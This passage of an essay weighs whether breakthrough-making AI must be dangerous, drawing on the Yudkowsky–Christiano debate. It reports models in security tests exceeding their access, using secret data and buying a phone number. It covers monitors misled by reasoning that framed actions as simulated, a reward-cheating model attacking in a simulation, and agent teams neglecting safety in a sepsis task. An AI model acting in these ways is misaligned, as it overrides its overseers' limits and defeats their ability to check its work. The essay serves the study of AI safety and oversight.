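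Anthropic searched for security incidents in about 481 million transcripts, including logs from subagents and tests outside cybersecurity, and found nothing else as severe as the four incidents. But the company didn't single out mathematical research when describing the search, and it published the results two months before the Riemann proof.

The mathematical runs are therefore weak evidence that a mind able to make discoveries is safe. In a security test, a model is asked to break into something and may have no legitimate way to succeed. A model working on a proof has much less reason to look for other people's passwords. Research on a new drug or computer chip might fall somewhere in between, because it requires money, equipment and other people's cooperation.

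### Whether dividing the work makes it safer

Dividing the work looks safer here. In each of the four incidents, a single copy of a model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. A worker with only one small question and a few minutes to answer it could hardly have got from a piece of secret data to buying a phone number.

Yudkowsky objects that a system can pursue a goal that none of its parts intends, as in the bureaucracy of one-day workers he discussed with Christiano. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied a more ordinary way for a group of well-meaning agents to go wrong. Claude models were asked to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs, one agent wrote the whole program. In others, a manager split it into eight modules and gave each to a different agent.

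The agents' program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it couldn't do both. The test had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, so the program needed to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. Every missed case was fatal, so the agents had to decide how many deaths to accept in order to save money.

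With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. On a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points, so a model's result on one task is a poor guide to its result on another.

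Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data or to fix a problem they noticed outside their own module. Across all the models, teams scored about 24 points below single agents. The gap shrank to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

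The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. An agent that can see the whole system and revise any part of it nearly fits the definition of an integrated mind, and adding one made the group safer in this experiment.

The experiment measured carelessness about a trade-off, though, and none of the teams tried to take control of anything. Dividing the work could make an AI system more careless but less able to carry out a long plan. All the models came from one company, and the agents shared a workspace and worked without people checking each step.

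Supporters of factored cognition can therefore reply that small steps are still easier to inspect. This is true of steps that look wrong on their own. For example, a supervisor would question a worker on a mathematics project who tried to buy a phone number. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors, which can stop an action as it happens, reliably catch the kind of behaviour seen in the four security-test incidents.

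Inspection works less well when the harm lies in how the steps fit together. Srinivasan and colleagues also had a reviewer approve every module, but this didn't reliably close the gap, even when they told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. The reviewers were copies of the same model, so people might have done better.

A single step can also have hidden effects. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky imagines asking an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check that the program works by running it, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Christiano's answer was to have a more capable overseer examine the AI's internal reasoning as well as its output.

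But a model's reasoning can mislead an overseer. Anthropic also tried a monitor that reviews a model's work afterwards, including its written reasoning. When it reviewed the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. In another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model hadn't described it. So an overseer probably has to judge a model's actions both with and without its reasoning.

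### Required danger and actual risk

The AI systems now making breakthroughs could carry serious risk even if breakthroughs do not require a dangerous mind. The claim that breakthroughs do require one covers every possible discoverer, so one safe discoverer is enough to refute it, and human history has plenty. A version restricted to AI is harder to refute, because nobody can yet show that a particular model is safe. The risk from current AI systems depends on the particular system, how a company trains it and what it can access.

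Christiano made the second claim in November 2026, when, according to Forbes Australia, he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His reason was that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This fault in how developers train models would be just as worrying in a system that never reframed anything.

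Anthropic has some evidence for this route to danger. It tested Claude models in a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face. None of the eight ordinary models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards attacked in 38% of runs.

If any AI able to make breakthroughs must be dangerous, a laboratory has no safe level of capability at which to pause and use AI for safety research. If the risk comes instead from how the AI is trained and what it can access, the laboratory can reduce it by working on both. In the Siren tests, describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, and telling it to stop and report when it lacked permission, cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. That is encouraging, but the tasks were routine, and a laboratory would need the model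 to keep following the instructions during months of research on a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

Yudkowsky's position is closer to the second claim than premise 5 suggests. He thinks that nobody is on course to build a safe system of this power in time, though he doesn't think it's impossible in principle. He also thinks that some failures will first appear in systems so capable that people won't get a chance to correct them. Falling rates of misconduct in today's models can't rule out such failures.
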